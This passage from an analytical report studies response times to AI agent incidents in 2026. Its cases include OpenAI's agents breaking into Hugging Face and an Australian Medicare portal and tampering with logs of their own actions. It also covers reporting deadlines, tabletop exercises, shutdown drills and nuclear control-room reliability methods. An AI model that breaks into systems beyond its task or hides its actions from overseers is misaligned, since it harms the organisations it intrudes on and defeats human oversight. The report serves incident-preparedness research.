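| OpenAI's own alert, 19 July | 5.6 hours | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Link to Hugging Face found, 20 July | Already under way | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The longest figure is about 275 times the shortest. Changing the start event can shift the answer by 54 days, compared with up to 10 days for changing the end event. An elicitation question about this kind of incident therefore needs to define the first warning especially carefully.

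Response time can be measured from the alert of 19 July to assess the on-call team, or from the first break-in to assess how to protect other companies, since the harm began then. OpenAI began stopping runs 8 days and 13 hours after the first break-in. Detection took 8 days and 7 hours of that time, or 97%, so an instant shutdown after detection would have saved at most 6 hours.

When the break-in started is debatable. Hugging Face's forensic timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, but puts the time inside the company's infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. That fits OpenAI's date of 11 July for the first theft of data from a Hugging Face machine. The earlier actions were preparation, and counting from them would add two days to every figure in the fourth row.

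The end points of these delays are uncertain too. The introduction to OpenAI's report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its table of events lists responders stopping runs on 19 July. Both may be right if "containment" meant removing the agents' accounts and blocking their routes back in, which responders mostly did in the first hours of 20 July. An analyst who read only the introduction would record a delay of between 12 and 36 hours instead of 5.6 hours.

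The shutdown also finished later than OpenAI first thought. Staff reported that all workloads for the model family had been shut down by 23 July, but the company dates the end of training and inference for the main model to 25 July. On 28 July it updated its first public account, OpenAI (2026), to say it had deactivated and encrypted the model. On 29 July staff shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which they had missed partly because it received little traffic. The last column of the table is a lower bound because nobody can rule out another copy.

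### Why Hugging Face's warning did not reach OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face did not know which model the agent ran on, so it could warn the public but not the model's developer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

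The two companies made the connection by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied it had already done so because the intruder had used them. Confirming whose system was responsible had taken four days from the public disclosure, even though OpenAI had read about the attack and contacted Hugging Face. A shared list of suspicious addresses and accounts might have identified the system in an hour, since OpenAI's server name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

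Hugging Face took at most a few days to detect the intrusion. The first break-in was on Saturday, and the company's post the following Thursday says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week". One of its repairs was to make sure that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

By either count, the victim, Hugging Face, responded faster than the developer, OpenAI. People familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI noticed the threat only well after Hugging Face had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

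### Eighty-four days to an email

OpenAI took much longer to tell the Australian government about an intrusion. In June, an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives the date as 18 June, or 19 June in Canberra. OpenAI found the intrusion in a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident, and told the government on 10 September.

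Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the times of events, in local time, from documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so detection took at most 54 days. The company then waited at least four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It sent the email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where it arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday.

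The agency then took more than five days to act on the email. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email on Friday afternoon, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. The agency started validating the warning on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday with the help of its own testers. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, at 5:26 pm that day and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email.

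The portal went offline 88 days after the intrusion, and about 82 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. Better handling of incoming email would have saved a day and a half. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. The company now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

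Both sides treated the incident as minor, and Services Australia rated its impact as low. The agent had accessed internal file names and aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. These delays are weak evidence about emergencies, because a government that learned of an agent moving through a hospital network would presumably not wait until Monday to validate the warning. They do show how slowly a warning can be handled when neither the sender nor the recipient thinks it is urgent, and a serious warning that looks minor at first may be handled the same way.

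### The other cases

Fewer dates are public for the remaining incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected behaviour together. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 9 August, 9 July and, for at least three of the reports, 25 May. The public therefore learned of these incidents 38, 69 and 114 days after OpenAI did.

The same month, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had used two Hugging Face accounts to probe Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. According to Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents probed' Hugging Face*, OpenAI replied that its August report had mentioned the probing, while researchers thought it went beyond what the report described. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing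 was part of the July break-in.

Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's disclosure, which the Anadolu Agency covered in July, involved three organisations and tests going back to April. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian local news story, dates a similar incident with one of Google's Gemini models to May and also mentions three companies. A single local story is weak evidence for the date, and its resemblance to Anthropic's case is another reason to check the date against a statement from Google.

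| Case | Start of incident | Company's first knowledge | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | End of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 19 July (alert); 20 July (link) | 20 July | 21 July | 29 July or later (censored) |
| OpenAI, earlier probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | By 26 August | September, for the newly found activity | 26 August, in part | Unknown |
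| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the government | Unknown; portal offline 15 September |
| OpenAI, six reports | Unknown for most; earliest October 2025 | 25 May to 9 August, where dated | Unknown | 16 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown |
| Google, three companies | May (weak source) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
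| Meta, real systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Between 21 July and 26 August | Unknown |

A detection date reported as "by 12 August" is also censored. Detection could have happened at any time between the intrusion and 12 August, so an analyst should enter a range of 0 to 54 days. An "unknown" entry gives even less information, and replacing it with the average of the others would assume that companies that don't disclose their dates are as fast as those that do.

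OpenAI went public two days after its alert in the Hugging Face case, when the victim had already announced the attack and called the police. For incidents in the table where no outsider had yet gone public, disclosure came 38 to 114 days after discovery. Outside pressure could explain the difference, but so could severity, since the Hugging Face break-in was the most serious of these incidents.

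### How the record is biased

An incident enters the record only after somebody finds it. Without the attack on Hugging Face, there would have been no wider review, and the Medicare intrusion might still be unknown. Statisticians call such data truncated because undiscovered incidents are missing from it, unlike censored cases, which are included.

Truncation makes detection look faster than it is. A record that closes on 1 December includes an incident from 18 June only if somebody found it within 166 days. Suppose the chance of discovery is the same every day and discovery takes 100 days on average. By 1 December, 19% of the incidents from 18 June would still be missing, and the average detection time of those in the record would be 61 days.

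Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they count recent infections. If f(t) is the assumed probability density of a delay t, F(t) the chance of a delay no longer than t, and c the number of days between the incident and the closing of the record, then a case found after t days should contribute

f(t) / F(c)

to the likelihood, instead of f(t) alone. This corrects the average if the assumed curve has the right shape. The data cannot test that shape beyond c days, so an analyst still has to ask experts how many incidents nobody has found.

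The companies also write most of the timelines. OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and it mentioned no earlier warnings. Willison's timeline, which he built from OpenAI's talk on 5 August, starts with the agents' activity in May but omits the team that noticed it and the alert of 27 June. Both appeared in the report of 26 August. An analyst coding the case in July would have measured the response time from 19 July, but by September could have measured it from May.

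OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine events between 7 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their review therefore covers the attack but not the missed warnings before it or the response after it, which are the periods that matter for response times. OpenAI also judged its own delay slightly differently in two documents published on the same day. Its technical report says that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its blog post says they "should" have.

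I think the OpenAI dates are still of some use. The company published embarrassing facts about itself, including the decision on 27 June, and the tabled Australian documents give the same date for the email. Those documents can also correct press accounts. The Guardian's timeline, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, says Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, but the tabled documents record several discussions between them on 19 September.

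OpenAI accounts for four of the seven rows in the table, including every row with a date for when the company first knew of the problem. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its past disclosures ad hoc and less frequent than ideal, but it has still disclosed more about dates than the other three companies. Ranking the four by the delays in the table would therefore penalise OpenAI for disclosing the most.

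Delays at one company also tend to resemble one another, because the same monitoring and the same managers lie behind them. If the correlation between them were 0.5, four OpenAI cases would carry as much information about AI companies in general as

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6

independent cases. And the incidents with known circumstances mostly happened in training or testing, where a company can stop its own runs without cutting off a paying customer. Fable 5's withdrawal in June is a better guide to how a company acts when customers depend on the model.

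### Deadlines for telling someone

Several laws now set a time limit for reporting AI incidents, and regulators may soon hold far more dates than companies have published.

| Rule | Status on 1 December 2026 | Clock starts | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
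| California's November proposal | Needs legislation | As in SB 53 | 48 hours instead of 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force for the most capable general-purpose models | The developer learns of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

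Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lets them send a short first report and add to it later, which addresses OpenAI's reason for the delay in the Medicare case. A company that has two days to report has to do so before it understands what happened, so officials should expect some early reports to be wrong.

OpenAI also aims to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations, as the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents would. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quotes an analyst who called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it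 remains internal and voluntary.

These rules set deadlines for reporting incidents but not for containing them. A developer could report an incident within an hour and leave the system running for a month without missing a deadline. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made a public statement within 72 hours of its alert, so a report sent to regulators then would have met New York's limit. By that time the agents had been at large for more than a week, and the last known checkpoint ran for another eight days.

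Early notice can still speed up containment if the recipient can act. Services Australia could not stop OpenAI's agents, but it took its portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw. If OpenAI had written to the agency on 12 August, the portal might have closed four weeks sooner.

The definitions also leave out many incidents. SB 53 covers, among other things, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare intrusion probably meets neither definition. The Hugging Face break-in might meet the second, because the agents tampered with the logs of their own actions, but a lawyer could dispute whether it materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

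### Whether reports arrive at the last moment

Experience with older disclosure rules suggests that a deadline affects when reports arrive. American fund managers have 45 days after the end of each quarter to report their shareholdings, and Susan Christoffersen, Erfan Danesh and David Musto found in a 2015 paper that most wait until close to the limit. Fund managers have a particular motive for delay, since rivals can copy their trades, but an AI company that fears a lawsuit or a falling share price also has reason to delay.

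Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, the same limit California sets for AI incident reports. Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined about 1.6 million side-effect reports from 2004 to 2014 and found that about 10% arrived late. Reports of a patient's death were more likely to be late. Fatal cases may take longer to investigate, but the finding is a reason not to assume that companies report the most serious incidents first.

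If AI developers behave like the fund managers, the times from discovery to notification will spike just before the deadline, with a tail of late reports after it. A lognormal curve would fit this badly because it has a single smooth hump. It would be better to ask experts for separate probabilities that a report comes well before the deadline, close to it, or after it. If reports do cluster at the deadline, cutting California's limit to 48 hours would bring many of them forward by almost two weeks, but it might not change how fast anyone stops a model.

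A shorter deadline also makes it more important to decide when the deadline starts running. European law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after they become aware of it. Twitter received a report of a breach over the Christmas holidays of 2018, but its data protection officer heard about it only on 7 January 2019, and the company notified Ireland's regulator the next day. The regulator ruled that Twitter should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, and fined it €450,000 in 2020. A regulator who applied the same reasoning to OpenAI could argue that the company discovered its problem on 27 June, when responders traced the alert to ExploitGym, or even in late May. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July would then have come 24 days after discovery, counting from the June date, or 56 days, counting from late May.

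## Exercises, role-play and forecasts of AI responses

The incidents of 2026 provide only a handful of response times, mostly from one company. Expert estimates could add to them, but searches of research papers, think-tank reports and news coverage found no published study in which experts directly estimated how fast AI companies or governments act on an incident warning or a shutdown order. Companies and intelligence agencies may hold unpublished estimates. In the closest published work, experts answered questions about other parts of AI risk, what would follow an AI disaster, or what they would do in an imaginary emergency.

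### What experts have estimated so far

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, has run the most similar elicitations with its co-authors. In an early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts turned an AI model's test scores into probabilities of harm. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated in two rounds how much AI would help criminals carry out cyberattacks. The nine were a convenience sample, so they may not represent the field.

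One of the ransomware models has ten risk factors, and the experts had to estimate each for five levels of AI capability, or 50 estimates per person. The whole process takes weeks or months. To shorten it, the researchers skipped any factor with a baseline probability of at least 85%.

In the procedure set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate probabilities and impacts, such as the size of a ransom. A slow response would therefore appear only indirectly, as a higher chance that an attack succeeds or as a larger loss. Adding response times might take only ten questions beyond the 50. Five would cover detection time, which experts would need to estimate at all five levels because a more capable agent may be better at hiding its activity. The other five stages of a response probably depend much less on capability, so one question each might be enough.

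Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that this kind of modelling fails for loss of control of an AI system because there is no agreed list of steps leading to such an event, no past catastrophe from which to estimate rates, and no mature test of whether a model is inclined to misbehave. These problems affect estimates of response times less, because a shutdown goes through much the same stages whatever the AI did to prompt it.

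Carlucci and colleagues used companies' safety frameworks, laws and other public documents to work out who controls what at a typical AI developer. The documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model but, unlike the power to approve wider use, do not identify who holds it. The companies may well have settled this internally, but outside experts estimating how long a decision to pause or restrict a model takes have to guess who makes it.

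Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about the thresholds at which an AI system should need further risk assessment or safety measures (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The answers concern when a company should act, not how quickly it would.

### Forecasts of what follows a disaster

A "warning shot" is an AI incident serious enough to alert people to a greater danger. In its 2024 study *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely human extinction from AI would be with and without a warning shot. They thought extinction was more than twice as likely if one occurred. Only four to six experts answered each question, and the warning shot in this question involved AI taking over administrative powers, without necessarily hurting anyone.

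The answer combines two effects. A warning shot would raise the estimate by showing that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but it might also lower the estimate by provoking governments to act. In another of the institute's 2024 studies, the incidents were a series of growing disasters that killed many people or did great damage. Participants who were already worried about AI thought extinction was less likely if these disasters occurred, mostly because they expected a stronger response. Neither study shows how fast anyone expected the response to be. A more useful question for an agency would be, "If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, what is the chance that a government would order the developer to stop the model within 48 hours?"

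Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting websites, have hosted versions of the warning-shot question. The searches found no resolved question on either site about how long a company took to stop a model or pause its training.

Forecasting sites often ask whether something will happen by a given date, so forecasting a delay takes several questions. Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that a company stops a model within one day of an order, 60% within three days and 75% within 30 days. The median then lies between one and three days, and there is a 25% chance that the shutdown takes more than 30 days or never happens. Someone also has to decide the correct answer to each question. For a question about the date of OpenAI's shutdown after the Hugging Face attack, they might have chosen 23 July, which was at least six days too early.

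### Predicting decisions by acting them out

Role-play can help predict what a company will decide, which engineers cannot answer. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, tested it on real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a protest by Dutch artists. They disguised each case and asked people to choose the actual outcome from a short list. In the role-plays, participants read a description of their role and then of the conflict, and negotiated with the people playing the other parties. Their decision counted as the forecast.

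| Method | Who made the forecast | Conflicts | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No one | 9 | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | Mostly students | 6 | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | Experts | 8 | 32% |
| Imagining oneself in each party's place | Naval postgraduates | 9 | 31% |
| Game theory | Game theorists | 6 | 37% |
| Structured analogies | Experts | 8 | 46% |
| Structured analogies | Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 8 | 60% |
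| Role-play | Mostly students | 6 | 64% |
| Role-play | Mostly students | 9 | 60% |

The figures for six conflicts come from an experiment Green published in 2002, and the others come from papers he and Armstrong published in 2007 and 2011. The unaided experts were confident in their forecasts, and the more experienced ones did no better than the rest.

With structured analogies, an expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how similar each is to the new one, and matches each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. The analyst then usually forecasts the outcome matched to the case the expert rated most similar. A lawyer predicting whether an AI developer will contest a shutdown order might list a drug company's response to a ban and a chipmaker's response to an export control. The 60% in the table is a reason to look for lawyers who worked on such cases themselves.

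Green and Armstrong think role-play does better because it reproduces the interaction between the parties. A conflict can go through several rounds of offers, threats and replies, which are hard for one person to work through in their head. The naval postgraduates' result supports this, since they thought hard about each party's point of view and barely did better than guessing. Officials and Anthropic spoke by phone several times on 12 June before the Commerce Department sent its letter, and each call could have changed what the other side did next.

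Armstrong's best-known role-play, published in 1977, is also the one that most resembles a shutdown order. Groups played the board of a drug company that had learned that one of its drugs was killing patients. None of the 57 groups took the drug off the market, and 79% chose to keep selling it and fight any attempt to ban it. Upjohn had done the same in 1969, when it went to court to keep its antibiotic Panalba on sale. Most people who only read about the case did not predict that decision.

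An agency could run a similar exercise with some people playing a developer's executives and others playing officials. If the executives contest the order in seven of ten sessions, the agency could use 70% as a starting estimate of the probability that the real company would contest it. The agency could then repeat the sessions with a larger fine to see whether that changes how often the executives contest the order. But Armstrong found that boards behaved less harmfully when he told them to represent everyone affected by the company, so the agency should also check whether a small change in the executives' instructions reverses the result.

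### Doubts about the role-play results

Green's 158 role-plays in 2002 covered only six conflicts, and the later studies reused some of them. Forecasts about the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together because they depend on the same description, so the number of conflicts is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of forecasts.

The researchers also chose the conflicts. Unaided experts did little better than guessing, which suggests that several of the outcomes were surprising. Experts would do better on more predictable disputes, and role-play would have less room to improve on their forecasts. For example, an expert who simply assumed that Anthropic would obey a legal order would have been right on 12 June.

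Green also used more people for role-play, with 933 participants for 158 forecasts (about six each), compared with 290 for 207 unaided forecasts. The extra people probably do not explain the whole difference in accuracy, since experts who worked together on structured analogies were no more accurate than those who worked alone. The game theorists also had only a short description to work from, whereas a consultant would normally study the parties in detail before forecasting.

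Green and Armstrong did most of this research themselves, so independent replications with newly chosen conflicts would be valuable, especially for questions with two outcomes, where guessing is right half the time. Role-play is still worth trying for an agency that has almost no past shutdown orders to learn from, because it takes few resources and may reveal a decision nobody had considered. It cannot provide response times, because players reach decisions in an hour that took the real parties weeks.

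### Tabletop exercises on AI emergencies

In a tabletop exercise, people receive a description of an emergency and discuss what they would do. The American research organisation RAND has run a series of these exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, of RAND, reports 52 two-hour sessions over a year and describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

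*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four role-play sessions about uncontrolled AI agents, which began in spring 2025. Players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. Only one group consisted entirely of officials.

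All four groups wanted to shut down systems that the attack might have infected but questioned whether the government could. They did not know which systems were most exposed, how to disconnect them safely or how to coordinate with the companies that ran them. They also had trouble choosing a response before they knew who was to blame, because an attack by China would call for military preparations and a rogue AI for quick cooperation with China. In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

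These sessions help identify possible delays but provide little basis for estimating their length. The note-takers recorded the issues that players raised and the capabilities and plans they wanted, but Smith and colleagues report no decision times. The exercise's designers scripted its longest delay, the week it took officials to identify the attacker.

European officials also had trouble with the early stages. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model the government had publicly backed, for cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the players spent time debating what was happening instead of responding. They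 could not test the model independently and had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against the developer would also mean admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. An agency asking experts how long a government takes to decide should therefore specify whether the government funds the developer.

In the second half, a rival company openly released the weights of an equally capable model. The officials then lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer, and a shutdown order would no longer have been enough.

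Other exercises provide less direct evidence about speed. In seven "Societal Warfare" games, China exploited Americans' anger about AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the players struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response "within useful time frames". Girven outlines another RAND scenario, in which China announced a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year and an American company claimed to have built it already. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures that would bypass the government's usual procedures. The time an official takes to decide may therefore depend on how urgent the warning sounds, so an elicitation question should include the warning's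 wording.

Government bodies have held their own exercises. The US government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend regular joint exercises for officials, companies and non-profit organisations, so that the people who would respond to an incident already know one another.

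Exercises inside AI companies could be more informative about company decisions, because the players would hold the real jobs. OpenAI told reporters that its teams work through a range of scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The searches found no published results from such exercises. The exercises could be more useful if someone recorded when a player first proposes a shutdown, when the group agrees to it, and which missing fact or person delayed the decision.

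### How exercises distort the times

A two-hour exercise makes some stages look faster than they are, because players have no other work, the facilitator has already gathered everyone needed for the decision, and nobody has to wait for a lawyer to call back. The time limit also hides how long slow decisions would take. If a group is still arguing when the facilitator moves on, its decision time is censored, meaning it is known only to be longer than the time allowed. If the group agrees just before the end, the time limit may have influenced the agreement more than the evidence did.

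But players may also be slower than a real crisis team, because they may be meeting for the first time and have no staff to look up which companies run a particular system or what the law allows. The debates in the European exercises might have been shorter with a full government department supporting each player. An analyst therefore can't correct exercise times by multiplying them all by the same factor.

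When staff know about an exercise in advance, its results leave out the time it would take to find them. An announced exercise on a Tuesday morning tests how a company responds when the right engineer is at her desk, but not whether the night shift has her current phone number. Even an unannounced exercise can become predictable if it always happens on a weekday.

Players in an exercise are probably more willing to shut a system down than real executives would be, because withdrawing an imaginary model loses no revenue, angers no customers and requires no explanation to shareholders. Anthropic had to consider all of these on 12 June, and did not withdraw its models when officials only asked. A role-play could give the executives a budget, a pending share sale and a bonus that depends on sales, but the players would still know that the money was not real. Exercise results are therefore better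 evidence of what information a company would look for first than of whether it would act.

### Drills that time a real shutdown

In a drill, staff carry out the shutdown procedure on a working system. Someone gives the instruction to withdraw a model, engineers revoke access, and automatic test requests show when the model stops responding. A drill can therefore measure the time from instruction to shutdown once the company has decided to act. It can also reveal that a cloud provider never received the instruction, which a tabletop exercise would probably miss.

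Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) credits one AI company with at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the previous 12 months, and with a written plan that names an incident commander and sets out a round-the-clock duty roster. This is evidence of preparation, but the searches found no AI company that has published response times from such a drill.

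Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" for organisations that use AI agents. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach any systems. It should test them together, because agents that stop when alone may behave differently in a group. Some products already promise to stop agents on command. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, an agent or a customer's whole account, and block the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims that its order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, which a stand-down drill could test. The drill should also cover what happens when staff restore access, since Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may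 have left dormant copies on other devices.

*AIR* reports measured times for shutdowns without human involvement. Containing the damage and restoring the earlier state typically took about as long as the agent's task itself. The system then wrote a rule to prevent the same incident, and the time this took varied more. But these tests involved single agents doing everyday tasks, and no company had to decide whether to give up a product.

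Most drills start when staff receive an alert or an instruction, so they leave out detection, which took up nearly all of the time between the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's first action to stop it. A separate test can cover detection. According to Axios, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automatic monitor ten times each. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only sometimes.

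Companies have good reason not to rehearse a model's withdrawal on paying customers, but they can run a drill on a test model with simulated customers or withdraw a real model from a few volunteers. Both kinds of drill omit some of the work of a full withdrawal, such as warning customers and moving them to another model. Drill times are therefore closer to a lower limit than to a typical time, especially for a company with many resellers.

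A few successful drills are also weak evidence that delays are rare. Suppose a company runs ten independent drills and completes every one within two hours. If each drill had a probability p of taking longer, the chance of ten successes in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁰. This stays above 5% for any p up to about 26%, so the results are consistent with one withdrawal in four taking longer than two hours. The company would need 59 successes in a row to show, at the same level of confidence, that fewer than one in 20 would take longer, and the result would apply only to withdrawals that resemble the drills.

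## Response times of nuclear control-room crews

Nuclear plants have timed their crews in drills and simulators for decades, and analysts have developed several ways to turn those times into probabilities. Their field, human reliability analysis, estimates the chance that people will fail at a safety-critical task, and failure in a control room often means acting too late.

The main comparison is between the time available for an action and the time required to complete it. Time available runs from the cue for the action, such as an alarm, until damage would occur if nobody acted. Engineers can often calculate it from physics, such as how fast water boils away. Time required runs from the same cue until the crew has finished. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a 2007 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides time required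 into diagnosis, which ends when the crew decides to act, and implementation, which includes fetching tools, walking to the equipment, operating it and checking that it worked.

Suppose a crew has 20 minutes to prevent damage and takes nine in a drill. The drill shows that the action is feasible, as would one success in three attempts. The NRC calls an action reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. To estimate reliability, an analyst needs to know how much the times vary, and three well-known methods obtain this in different ways.

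### THERP: a curve of minutes elapsed

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories published the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. The handbook lists error rates for simple steps, such as choosing the right switch. For diagnosis, it relates the chance of failure to the minutes since the crew received a clear signal that something was wrong.

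| Minutes since the signal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed a single abnormal event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 0.01% |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.001% |

If damage would occur after 20 minutes and the action takes 4 minutes, the crew has 16 minutes for diagnosis, and the curve gives a chance of failure between 2% and 3%. If damage would occur after 14 minutes instead, the crew has 10 minutes for diagnosis and the chance rises to 10%.

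Swain and Guttmann had few measurements of how long crews take to diagnose accidents, so they based the curve mostly on judgment, as its round powers of ten suggest. Their bounds allow the true figure to be ten times higher or lower at 30 minutes, and 30 times higher or lower at 60 minutes. Analysts can adjust the result for stress or for a second abnormal event, but the starting point is the same whether the fault is obvious or obscure.

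### HCR/ORE: the median and the spread

The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for American electricity companies, based its method on simulator measurements. The name HCR/ORE stands for Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

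P(failure) = 1 − Φ(ln(Tw/T½) / σ)

Tw, the time window, is the time available minus the time needed to carry out the action. T½ is the crews' median response time, and σ is the spread of the lognormal curve assumed for their times. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5.

In a hypothetical case, damage occurs 30 minutes after the alarm and the action takes six minutes, so Tw is 24 minutes. If the median crew responds in eight minutes and σ is 0.6, then ln(24/8)/0.6 is 1.83, Φ(1.83) is 0.966, and the chance of failure is 3.4%. That chance falls to 0.3% if σ is 0.4 and rises to 8.5% if σ is 0.8. If σ stays at 0.6 but the median crew needs 16 minutes, the chance is 25%. An analyst who gets the median by asking operators could easily make an error of that size, because operators may be optimistic about their own speed.

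The formula is less believable for long windows. If the crew has two hours to decide instead of 24 minutes, it gives a failure chance of about three in a million, because a lognormal curve leaves out crews that settle on the wrong diagnosis and never respond. Analysts therefore often combine the formula with a separate estimate of the chance that a crew misreads the situation.

### IDHEAS-ECA: two uncertain times

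HCR/ORE treats the time window as a fixed number, but the time available is uncertain too, since a fire can spread faster or slower than engineers expect. The NRC's newer method, set out by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, lets analysts give a distribution for both times. The chance of running out of time, Pt, is the chance that time required R exceeds time available A. If both follow normal curves and are independent,

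Pt = 1 − Φ((μA − μR) / √(σA² + σR²))

where μ is the mean of each time and σ here is its standard deviation in minutes.

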